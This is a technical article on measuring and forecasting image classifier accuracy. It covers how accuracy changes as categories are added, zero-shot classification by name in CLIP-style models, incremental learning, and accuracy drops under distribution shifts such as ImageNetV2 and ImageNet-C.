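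Under the formula's assumptions, a tester can put limits on expected accuracy without fitting anything. Expected accuracy cannot rise as the list grows, and it cannot fall below the accuracy on k₁ categories, raised to the power (k₂ − 1)/(k₁ − 1), where k₂ is the new list size. The lower limit holds because the average of a power is never less than the same power of the average. A classifier with 90% accuracy on 100 categories should get between 81% and 90% on 200. On 1,000 categories the limits are 35% and 90%, which is too wide a range to be much use, so extrapolating that far requires an estimate of how C is distributed.

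That estimate is difficult because a test with few categories cannot reliably distinguish very high values of C from even higher ones. In the example above, images with C = 0.999 beat all 99 rivals in a 100-category test about 91% of the time, and images with C = 0.99999 nearly always do. With 10,000 categories, however, accuracy is almost zero for the first group and about 90% for the second. If the tester used the observed share of beaten rivals as C, every image classified correctly in the test would get C = 1 and be predicted to stay correct however many categories were added.

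Researchers have tried three main ways around this.

**Kernel density estimation**, which Kay's group used, smooths the wrong categories' scores on one image into a continuous curve. The estimate of C is the share of the area under the curve that lies below the right category's score. The result depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. Raising an uncertain estimate to a high power also biases the forecast upward. If the true C is 0.999 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.998 or 1, the estimate is right on average, but the forecast for 1,000 categories averages 57% when the true figure is 37%.

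**Regression**, which Zheng's group proposed in 2017, uses the accuracy curve for smaller lists instead of the scores. It fits a distribution of C, built from a set of standard curves, to the observed accuracies. This avoids the bias from raising estimates to a power, but the forecasts vary more between samples of categories.

*Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) introduces **CleaneX**, which uses both kinds of information. A small neural network estimates C from all the scores for an image. The network is trained so that putting its estimates into the formula reproduces the observed accuracy at every list size up to k₁.

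The figures below compare forecast accuracy for 400 categories with the true accuracy in Zheng's 2017 test on Telugu characters. The kernel figures use whichever of two smoothing rules usually came closer to the true accuracy.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Regression, from 100 | Kernel, from 100 | Regression, from 20 | Kernel, from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 98.6% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 96.1% | 49.0% |
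| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 72.1% | 70.9% | 88.2% | 74.7% |
| Support vector machine | 54.5% | 59.7% | 43.7% | 67.3% | 51.6% |

Using data from 100 categories, regression estimated accuracy on the longer list to within about 5 percentage points for all three classifiers. Using data from only 20, its estimates were off by as much as 17 points, and the kernel method's by almost 50. The theory assumes marginal classifiers, and none of these is marginal, so the test is harder than the theory requires. However, it used only one random choice of characters.

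On photographs of 1,672 people the kernel method did better. Starting from 400 people, Zheng and colleagues found a typical error of 2.4 points for the kernel method and 5.0 for regression. From 100 people the errors were 5.3 and 11.3 points. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.)

Slavutsky and Benjamini compared all three methods on everyday objects, faces and brain scans, repeating each test with 50 random choices of starting categories. CleaneX had lower errors than regression in every case, by 18 to 32%. It beat the kernel method by 7% on objects and 73% on brain scans, but the kernel method did better on faces, by 38%. CleaneX is probably the best default, but the ranking varies with the data, so a tester should hide half of the available categories, forecast the accuracy on all of them, and see which method comes closest.

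The accuracy of an estimate depends on the number of starting categories as well as how much the list grows. In simulations by Zheng's group, regression's worst typical error when the list doubled was 3.2 points starting from 500 categories and 0.9 points starting from 5,000. When the list grew twentyfold, the errors were 9.8 and 5.4 points, respectively.

Some testers have only a few published accuracies and no scores. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, designed a method for this situation, for use with systems that identify people. It fits a curve with two parameters, which reflect how much identifying information the system has and how unevenly that information is spread over the population. For machine-learning systems that recognise people by their faces, movements or writing, the typical error was 10.2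 points when the test covered a tenth of the final population, compared with 17.5 points for a simple exponential curve. When the test covered only a thousandth, the method's error was 23.4 points, not much better than the 28.7 from picking a number at random.

Given these errors, two famous forecasts are little more than guesses, because they extrapolate much further than researchers have checked. Kay's group, whose classifier was right more than 75% of the time on 1,750 photographs, estimated that accuracy would fall below 10% only with about 3 billion photographs. Rocher and colleagues forecast that a face-recognition system tested on a million faces would correctly identify 62% of people among the world's population.

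### When the assumptions fail

**The new categories differ from the old ones.** The formula works only if the test categories are a random sample of the planned list. Testers tend to start with the species they have pictures of, which are usually common and distinctive. If the remaining 900 species include 50 similar warblers, an estimate based on the first 100 won't account for them.

Random sampling doesn't completely solve the problem of near-duplicates. For example, a planned list of 1,000 categories might consist of 500 look-alike pairs, with a classifier that guesses at random between the two members of a pair but makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy on the full list is 50%. In a random sample of 100 categories, only about one in ten has its partner present, so accuracy is about 95%. Even with the exact value of C for every image, the formula predicts 68% for the full list, because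 it treats the rivals as independent draws. A given look-alike could therefore be drawn twice or not at all, whereas the real list contains each one exactly once.

The remedy is to search the planned list for closely related categories and test those pairs directly. It also helps to merge categories that mean the same thing, like ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses", before the test.

**The classifier is not marginal.** An image-text model is marginal if it scores each category name separately, without reference to the rest of the list. A supervised classifier learns the weights for all of its categories together, so retraining it with more categories also changes the scores for the old ones. A tester can still remove categories from a trained network and recompute its accuracy. This measures how that network performs on shorter lists, but a network trained on a shorter list might perform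 differently.

The forecast can be too low when the classifier is retrained, because more categories bring more pictures, and the encoder may learn better features from them. In the experiment with ten groups of similar categories, about a third of the categories had a lower error in the shared network than in the separate ones. Zheng's group saw something similar in 2016. A deep network scored 99.5% on 20 Telugu characters and 98.6% on 400, and the forecasts of 97.3% and 95.7% were both too low. Assuming no change would have been more accurate. Slavutsky and Benjamini suggest using the amount by which a retrained classifier beats the forecast to measure how much its features have improved.

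**New categories may have fewer training images.** The formula assumes that the classifier learns the new categories as well as the old ones. This is unlikely if the first 100 species have thousands of training images each and the rest have a few dozen.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, give a mathematical argument for how much this matters. Their paper is mainly about language models, but the argument applies to any classifier. Let D be the total number of training examples and d the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Under their assumptions, the error grows in proportion to

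k^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Adding categories makes classification harder in two ways, each contributing a factor of k^(1/d). If D stays the same, each category has fewer examples, so a new image is typically further from the nearest training example of its own category. The categories also lie closer together, so the classifier's answer has to change over a shorter distance. Collecting more images to keep the number per category constant removes the first factor but not the second.

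The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, by sorting the same pictures into different numbers of groups. When each group contained related things, the error rose with the number of groups in a way that fits d = 6.45. At that value, ten times as many categories roughly doubles the growing part of the error if the total number of pictures is fixed, and raises it by about 43% if the number per category is fixed. When the groups were random, the error hardly changed. A random group might contain apples, buses and otters, so the classifier has to recognise all of the original categories however few groups there are.

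The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. An earlier estimate of d for these pictures was 15, give or take 5. Hajaj and Gillies also kept the number of images per category almost constant, and their error still doubled with each tenfold increase in categories. The argument is more useful for explaining why sparse data increases error than for predicting the size of the increase.

### A check against millions of faces

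Face identification has the longest category lists tested. Each person in the database, or gallery, is a category, and the system must find the person who matches a new photograph. The people in a gallery are also closer to a random sample from one pool than species are.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests commercial face recognition systems on photographs that their developers have never seen. Its report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) used police photographs of 12 million people. When the person was in the gallery, the best systems failed to rank that person first in only about 0.1% of searches. If every photograph had the same C, its chance of losing to a random stranger would have to be about one in 12 billion.

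The photographs do differ a great deal, as the formula implies. The report attributes most of the remaining failures to ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures. These photographs match badly in a gallery of any size, so the failure rate rises only slowly as the gallery grows. For every system tested, up to 18 years of ageing raised the number of misses considerably more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million.

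Near-duplicates cause errors here too. Many users need the system to return nobody when the person isn't in the gallery, so they ignore matches below a certain score. When Grother and colleagues set that score so that only one in a thousand searches for an absent person produced a false match, the two best systems missed 3 to 5% of the people who were present. Twins and look-alikes were one reason, because their scores are as high as those of genuine matches between old or poor photographs.

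The results support the general idea behind the formula, that a classifier can stay accurate on an enormous list of categories if nearly all of its images have a C extremely close to 1. They don't test the forecasting methods, because the report contains only measurements. They also come mostly from good, front-facing photographs taken with an attendant present. On pictures from self-service kiosks, even the more accurate systems often failed more than 20% of the time.

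### Partial credit for near misses

A classifier whose forecast accuracy on 1,000 species is too low may still be useful if its mistakes are small. Mistaking a whipsnake for a ribbon snake is a smaller error than mistaking it for a sundial, but top-1 accuracy counts both as wrong.

Deng and colleagues proposed a score that separates the two, based on the WordNet distance they used to measure density. A correct answer gets no penalty, and neither does a more specific one, such as "catamaran" for a picture labelled "sailboat". For any other answer, the penalty is the height of the lowest group that contains both the answer and the label. The penalty is 3 for the ribbon snake and 16 for the sundial. More general answers are also penalized, so a classifier can't get a perfect score by calling everything an animal.

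The classifier normally names the most probable category, but it can use the same costs to name the one with the lowest expected cost instead. Suppose it gives a picture a 30% chance of being a sundial, 25% a ribbon snake, 25% a whipsnake and 20% some other snake. Confusing a sundial with any of the snakes has a cost of 16, and confusing one of the snakes with another has a cost of 3. "Sundial" is the most probable answer, but it has a 70% chance of being wrong, so its expected cost is 0.7 × 16, or 11.2. The expected cost of "ribbon snake" is 0.3 × 16 + 0.45 × 3, or 6.15. The classifier should therefore choose "ribbon snake". Even if that is wrong, the user will probably still know it's a snake.

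On the full 10,184 categories, this rule lowered the average cost for all four of Deng's methods. The drops were modest, but they may rule out many wrong answers, because moving up one level in WordNet can more than double the number of categories in a group. The rule needs reasonably accurate probabilities, since an overconfident classifier will still choose the sundial.

Group labels can also help in training. When Hajaj and Gillies labelled each training image with both its category and its group, the error on their 100 categories fell from 18.3% to 17.3%. The error for convertibles fell from 14.2% to 10.2%, perhaps because a convertible mislabelled as a "sports car" still had the correct group label.

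The simplest approach is often to report accuracy at several levels, as Fergus did for DeepFaune. The right level depends on the use. WordNet distance reflects how people group words, not the consequences of a mistake. An edible mushroom and a deadly one can be close neighbours in the hierarchy, so a tester who cares about that difference has to set the penalties for errors by hand.

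## Adding categories by name, without retraining

An image-text model such as CLIP can add a new category given only its name, and it works with any list of names. But the model may assign each added name to images that belong to existing categories, and some names reduce accuracy far more than others.

### How matching by name works

CLIP learned to match 400 million web images with their text, so a tester can use category names in place of that text:

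1. Put each category name into one or more short templates, such as "a photo of a badger".
2. Run each phrase through the text encoder and scale the resulting list of numbers to length one. With several templates, average the lists for each category. Call the result t_c.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder and scale its list, f(x), in the same way.
4. Score each category as f(x) · t_c, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and choose the highest.

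To add "muntjac", the tester computes one more t_c. Because the model is a marginal classifier, the other scores stay the same, so its answer for an old photograph can change only if "muntjac" scores higher than the previous top category. If the photograph shows no muntjac, adding the name can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse.

### A test with growing lists

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how much accuracy a longer list costs. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories of small pictures come in 20 groups of five, such as insects, flowers and household furniture. They took three measurements:

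- Separate accuracy: the model classifies each group's pictures using only that group's five names, and the result is the average over groups.
- Extensibility: the groups merge one at a time, bringing both their names and their pictures, until the list has all 100 categories. The result is the average accuracy over all the stages, for many random orders.
- Stability: the pictures come from one group throughout, while the other groups contribute only their names, as distractors. The result is again an average over stages, orders and groups.

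| Model | Separate accuracy | Extensibility | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-101 image encoder | 68.3% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 image encoder | 78.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 image encoder | 79.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| SLIP, ViT-B/16 image encoder | 63.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| CoOp, ViT-B/16 image encoder | 83.6% | 76.9% | 76.7% |

(SLIP is a CLIP variant with an extra training task on images alone. CoOp is CLIP with templates tuned on 16 labelled pictures per category, so it isn't working from names only.)

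The drop from 68.3% to 55.4% understates the effect of the full list. The 55.4% is an average over every stage, including the first, when the list has only five names, so accuracy with all 100 names must be lower.

Adding names hurt accuracy much more for some groups than for others. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, CLIP classified 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly when it had only the five insect names to choose from, and 57.0% after the names from the other 19 groups were added. Stability was about half a point below separate accuracy for flowers, but 21 points below for medium-sized mammals. This is probably because no other group contains a flower, whereas foxes and raccoons can be confused with wolves, squirrels and beavers from other groups. CLIP probably confuses "caterpillar" with "worm" in the same way.

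On two sets of ImageNet groups, extensibility was 1.4 to 3.6 points below separate accuracy for every model except CoOp, which lost 0.1 points on one of the sets. One set consists of small groups of related animals, such as four salamanders or four crabs. In that set, the categories hardest to tell apart are on the list from the start, so later additions lower accuracy less.

Ren and colleagues also merged three whole datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that stability was 25 to 34 points below accuracy on the datasets separately. Some of that loss is an artefact of overlapping labels. The merged list has both "cat" and "tiger cat", so a correct but more specific answer can count as an error.

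Merging datasets of flowers, pets and cars lowered stability by at most 0.1 points but extensibility by 2.5 to 9 points. Since the added names caused almost no errors, the fall in extensibility must come from the averaging, which gives larger datasets more weight once the pictures are pooled. Stability is therefore a better measure of how much new names harm classification.

### Why a few names can do great damage

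Ren and colleagues traced the errors to category names whose text encodings are too similar. For the ViT-B/32 model, the cosine similarity between a picture and its own category's name averaged 0.26, compared with 0.20 across all pairs of pictures and names. The median margin between the correct name and the highest-scoring wrong name was 0.005. The classifier only compares similarities, so low values aren't a problem in themselves, but with such a small margin, a new name that matches the picture only slightly better than the correct one will be chosen instead.

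To find the worst case, they searched the nouns in WordNet for the three that would lower accuracy most. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. Some of these names are reasonable answers, since equidae is the horse family and "bitmap" fairly describes any tiny, pixelated picture. A classifier can choose a name because it fits something about the picture other than the category the tester had in mind. Names not chosen for their effect on the test pictures should usually lower accuracy much less.

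Spreading the names further apart is not enough to fix this. SLIP's text encodings are much more spread out than CLIP's, but with the same type of image encoder, its extensibility was 12.8 points below its separate accuracy, compared with 7.1 points for CLIP. SLIP matches images to their own names less closely, and it was trained on less data.

In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 60 models with different combinations of image encoder, text encoder and dataset. Larger text encoders spread the encodings out but weakened the match between images and text. For most image encoders, average accuracy fell once the text encoder passed a certain size. With a standard image encoder, a text encoder of 18 million parameters did about as well as one of 63 million (38.1% and 37.7%).

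They attribute the loss to overfitting, and stronger regularisation of the text encoder removed it. Their models trained on 3 or 12 million pairs, so the effect may be weaker in models that train on billions.

### What has improved since 2022

Accuracy on long lists of common categories has risen considerably. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) compared models on ImageNet's 1,000 categories using only the category names. The original CLIP scored 77.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 85.0%.

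Specialised training has helped more with unusual names. In *IchthyoNoma*, Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol (2026) tested models on seven kinds of Bangladeshi freshwater fish. Given scientific names, a small version of CLIP scored 15.4% on one set of photographs, close to chance, while BioCLIP 2 scored 70.0%.

Very long lists of similar categories remain hard. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures of 3,403 species from ten groups of organisms. BioCLIP 2 identified the biological class, such as birds or mammals, 87.4% of the time, and the scientific name 54.4% of the time. The best of 18 multimodal language models scored 73.1% on class and 26.9% on scientific name. Even the 54.4% may overstate BioCLIP 2's ability, because the pictures come from the collection it was trained on.

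Some tests now use lists of names far longer than any set of test pictures could cover. *WikiCLIP* (2026) matches pictures to 2 million Wikipedia entries, but the test pictures in its main benchmark show only about 3,100 of them. The rest serve only as distractors, as in Ren's stability measure. The benchmark also reports separate scores for entries that did and didn't appear in training, which helps show whether accuracy carries over to newly added names.

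### The choice of words

The text encoder turns each name into the category's weights, so rewording a name changes the classifier. Volkov and colleagues got 81.1% accuracy from SigLIP 2 with ImageNet's original WordNet names, 83.5% with clearer names, and 85.0% after averaging those clearer names over seven templates.

Wording can matter far more for specialised categories. In the fish test, BioCLIP 2 scored 35.8% with local names in Roman letters, 72.4% with English names and 70.0% with scientific names, all on the same photographs. With names in Bengali script, its accuracy averaged over species was no better than chance. With scientific names, its score ranged from 56.1% to 77.1% depending on which single template was used. On a second set of photographs, replacing *Catla catla* with *Gibelion catla*, another scientific name for the same species, raised overall accuracy by 5.1 points,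 while replacing it with a third name, *Labeo catla*, lowered overall accuracy by 3.5 points.

It therefore makes sense to try several names for a new category, and perhaps to combine them. In tests on easily confused species, *CrypticBio* (2025) got its best results overall from text that gave both the scientific and common names.

However, trying many wordings on the final test images will overstate accuracy. Volkov and colleagues found that "a origami polecat" scored 84% on ImageNet's polecats, while the next-best template scored 52%. None of the images shows origami, and only 32% have the correct label, so the phrase may have fit the mislabelled images by chance.

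### Classification without a list

A multimodal language model can also name an object without being given a list of categories. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) asked 13 such models "What type of object is in this image?" about images from ten datasets, and scored the replies in four ways. Text inclusion checks whether the label's exact words appear in the reply. Llama inclusion has a small language model judge whether the reply fits the label. Semantic similarity compares text encodings of the whole reply and the label, and concept similarity does the same with the best-matching part of the reply.

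These measures can give very different results. On datasets of car and aircraft models, one version of LLaVA-OneVision got 0.0% on text inclusion but 76.7% on Llama inclusion, the highest of the 13. It also had the lowest concept similarity, which suggests that many of its replies were correct but as general as "car", and so useless to someone who needs the make and year.

Adding "Be specific." to the question made the answers worse. Naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5% of the generic answers into specific ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, by up to 13 points for the Qwen2-VL models. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, matched something else in the picture, so the single-label problem affects these tests too. The models still performed well below CLIP and SigLIP when those two were given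 the list of category names.

Later work gives the model some unlabelled pictures to show what kind of answer the task needs. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026), the model labels these pictures itself, then relabels each one over several rounds, using the others as examples. This beat the CLIP-based methods that work without a list of category names. *Efficient Vocabulary-Free Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) instead collects the names that a multimodal model generates for a few pictures and uses them as the label set, so any category the model never generates is missing.

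Kisel and colleagues report that a multimodal model given a list of category names answers from outside the list more often as the list gets longer.

### Extending a trained classifier in stages

If developers extend a supervised classifier by training it only on pictures of new categories, an old category is never the right answer during that training. The training therefore lowers the old categories' scores and changes the encoder's features to suit the new categories. Accuracy on the old categories can then collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a classifier that learns 100 categories in ten batches of ten might end up recognising only the last batch, which would limit its accuracy on all 100 to 10%.

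Retraining on all the old and new pictures together avoids forgetting, but it takes a lot of computation and requires keeping the old pictures. Less demanding remedies include mixing in a sample of old pictures, known as replay, and penalising changes to the weights that matter most for the old categories. BioCLIP 2 was trained with replay, using general web images mixed in with the biological ones. Forgetting can also return when developers fine-tune an image-text model on each new batch. Researchers are actively developing methods for extending CLIP in stages, as in *Unlocking Patch-Level Features for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026).

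*ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of marine molluscs, compares classifying by name with training on the categories, although its trained models learned all the categories at once instead of in stages. BioCLIP 2 scored 88.0% from scientific names alone, and the best of 23 fine-tuned models scored 84.4%. With 3,958 test pictures, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious concern is that BioCLIP 2 may have trained on some of the test pictures, most of which come from iNaturalist, a public website for wildlife sightings. The result shows that, for a specialised subject, classifying by name can compete with training, but not that it is better.

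There is also a middle route, which adds a category through labelled pictures but leaves the encoder alone. The software stores the encodings of the labelled pictures, finds the ones nearest to a new picture, and takes a majority vote. Volkov and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with SigLIP 2:

| Labelled pictures per category | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.6% | 67.2% | 73.4% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 85.4% |

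Names alone gave 85.0%, so on these mostly familiar categories a good name was as useful as several hundred labelled pictures. Combining names with labelled pictures requires fewer pictures. Over ten datasets, Garosi and colleagues raised one CLIP model's average accuracy from 72.9% with names alone to 79.8% by adding 16 labelled pictures per category. Qwen2-VL rose from 61.3% to 79.0% when each request included the 16 labelled pictures most similar to the one being classified.

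### Choosing a route and retesting

Names are the natural first choice when the list of categories changes often and people commonly write the categories' names next to pictures. They are a poor choice for a factory's part numbers, or for fish that users know only by their Bengali names, where even a few labelled pictures may do better. If the list is stable and there are plenty of labelled pictures, training is usually worth the effort. On ImageNet, EVA-02 beats SigLIP 2 even with the corrected labels of Kisel and colleagues. With either method, it helps to leave out categories that cannot occur, such as species that don't live in the region.

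After adding a name to an image-text model, the tester can reuse the stored encodings of the old test pictures and compute only the new name's scores. The model's answer changes only for pictures where the new name scores higher than every old name. Someone should look at these pictures, since the new name may be a valid answer for some of them. The tester also needs pictures of the new category, scored against the full list of names, and separate pictures for choosing the new name's wording.

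Further training can change any answer, so a retrained classifier has to repeat the whole old test. Old and new categories need separate scores, because good results on the new ones can hide losses on the old. Whether categories are added by name or by retraining, each new version should be compared with the first version as well as the most recent one. Ten additions that each lowered accuracy on the original categories by half a point would look harmless one at a time, but together they would lower it by five points.

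## Measuring the drop on images from other sources

How much accuracy a classifier loses under a distribution shift depends heavily on where the new images come from. Good ImageNet classifiers lost about 11 points on new web photographs collected by the original procedure, and about 30 on photographs taken by blind people. In many comparisons, a model's accuracy on the original test predicts its accuracy on the shifted one quite closely. Testers therefore have to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy to tell whether one model is more robust than another.

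### Choosing a shifted test set

A natural shift consists of unmodified images from another source. A synthetic shift consists of existing images that someone has altered, for example with noise or blur. These are the main test sets that use ImageNet's categories:

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by the same procedure | 1,000 |
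| ObjectNet | Unusual poses, viewpoints and settings | 113 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures, graffiti | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that one classifier got wrong | 200 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and so on | 1,000 |
| VizWiz-Classification | Photographs taken by blind people | 200 |
| CNS-Bench | Generated pictures with gradually stronger weather or style | 100 |

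For ObjectNet, hired workers photographed objects with prescribed poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. People rarely post pictures of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, so web collections contain few such images. Because pose, viewpoint and background all change at once, a drop in accuracy on ObjectNet can't be traced to any one of them. Some of its labels are also doubtful, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that a substantial drop remains after allowing for that.

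Scores on ImageNet-A need more careful interpretation, because the dataset contains only images that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified wrongly. The images are labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. ResNet-50's near-zero score is therefore a result of how the images were chosen. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among the more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The filtering seems to have selected images that were hard for one generation of models, and later models improved on them quickly.

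ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images, each at five levels of severity. Its makers compare a classifier's losses with those of AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use the relative version of this measure. If E₀ is the error rate on unaltered images and E_s is the error rate at severity s, then for one corruption

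relative corruption error = (sum of E_s − E₀ for the classifier) ÷ (sum of E_s − E₀ for AlexNet)

If a classifier's error is 20% on clean images and 24%, 28%, 34%, 44% and 60% at the five severities of a corruption, the increases add up to 90 points. If AlexNet's increases add up to 150, the classifier's relative corruption error is 0.60. The final figure is the average over all the corruptions. A plain version doesn't subtract the clean error E₀, so it favours classifiers that are accurate to begin with. The relative version can favour classifiers that are already wrong on most clean images, because their error can't rise much further.

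Real photographs can be flawed in ways that ImageNet-C doesn't cover. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari) tests 100 models on 8,900 phone photographs that blind people took to find out what was in front of them. All the models were less accurate on these than on ImageNet, by 15.7 to 42.3 points. The best, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. Blur and bad framing explain only part of the drop, since accuracy on photographs without such flaws was still 12.6 to 38.1 points lower than on ImageNet. Rotated and partly covered objects caused larger losses than blur, although only 169 photographs had a covered object.

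The same study tested whether ImageNet-C is a good substitute for photographs with real flaws. Across models, each additional point on ImageNet-C was associated with a gain of only about 0.56 points on the flawed photographs.

Most of these sets treat a shift as either present or absent, although snow can lightly dust an object or bury it. Dünkel and colleagues made the shift continuous by training a small add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion for each category and each shift. Raising the add-on's strength makes the shift more severe. Their benchmark has eight styles and six kinds of weather at five strengths. A filter removes images that no longer show the right object, and a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images were still wrong.

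When the strength of a shift can be adjusted, a tester can look for the failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets a picture wrong. Failures built up gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style most came at about the same strength, perhaps because "comic book" is an ImageNet category. Model rankings sometimes changed with strength. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer beat the other models at low strength but did worse at high strength. A single average across strengths can therefore favour the wrong model for a site with mild weather.

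Generated pictures differ from photographs even before any shift is applied, and the generator may change other things along with the snow. They are still useful for checking general claims, such as earlier reports that classifiers built from image generators cope well with distribution shifts. On a sample of the snow and cartoon pictures, one such classifier lost 10.6 points on average, while two ordinary ones lost 7 and 5. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built one from a different kind of generator and also did not find the robustness reported earlier.

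### ImageNetV2 and the dispute about its drop

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet validation images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether the scores still held for new images. They rebuilt the test as closely as they could:

1. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, the main source of the original images, using only pictures uploaded in a similar period.
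2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select the ones that showed a given category. At least ten workers saw each grid, and original validation images were mixed in.
3. For each picture they calculated the selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
4. For each category they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones did too.
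5. They reviewed the 10,000 pictures themselves and removed any with a wrong label.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, most by 11 to 14 points.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on ImageNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

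The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which cancels about five years of progress in the competition. But the ranking hardly changed. PNASNet went from first to third, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Call a model's accuracy on all possible images from the original source A, and its accuracy on all possible images from the new source B. Then

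drop = (original score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

The last part is random variation from sampling the new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, this variation is almost certainly under 2 points, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

The first part is overfitting to the test set. Researchers keep the designs that do well on the validation images, and some of these may do well only on those images. Later models have been through more rounds of selection, so if overfitting were the main cause, they should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, 1.11 points for each point on ImageNet. In a repeat with CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.69 points for each point on the original test set. This is good evidence against overfitting that grows over time, but it doesn't rule out a fixed loss that affects all models equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

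The remaining middle part is a difference between the two sources. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, they drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, again with checked labels.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
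| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled images they kept. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, even though the matched set's average selection frequency, 0.73, was a little above the original images' 0.71.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason for this. Votes from about ten workers give only a noisy estimate of a picture's true selection frequency. The Flickr candidates included many poor pictures, while the ImageNet images had already passed a filter. If eight out of ten workers select a picture from each source, the Flickr picture is therefore more likely to be a worse one that got lucky, but matching on votes treats the two as equally clear.

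They illustrate the effect with coins. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another only fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. The kept coins now have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they will land tails about half the time on later flips.

In a simple version of their mathematical model, ten votes per picture produce a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 votes, the ImageNet share rises to 91%. Adding votes shrinks the bias but never eliminates it.

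Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the original images cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two ways of correcting for the remaining noise in the votes reduced it further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues prefer the second estimate, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points.

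So about 8 of the 11.7 points probably come from the new pictures being less clear. Those pictures are still harder for classifiers, but the full drop shouldn't be read as the normal loss of accuracy on new photographs of equal quality. The less clear pictures are still recognisable, since Shankar's group found that people do about equally well on the two test sets. Neither study's explanation affects the ranking of models, so ImageNetV2 remains useful for comparing them.

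### Effective robustness

Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that would give the first classifier credit for this. They fit a line to ordinary models and use it to predict a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. Then

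effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted by the line

By Recht's line, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness is its actual ImageNetV2 score minus this prediction, which is 3.4 points if it scores 72% and zero if it scores 68.6%.

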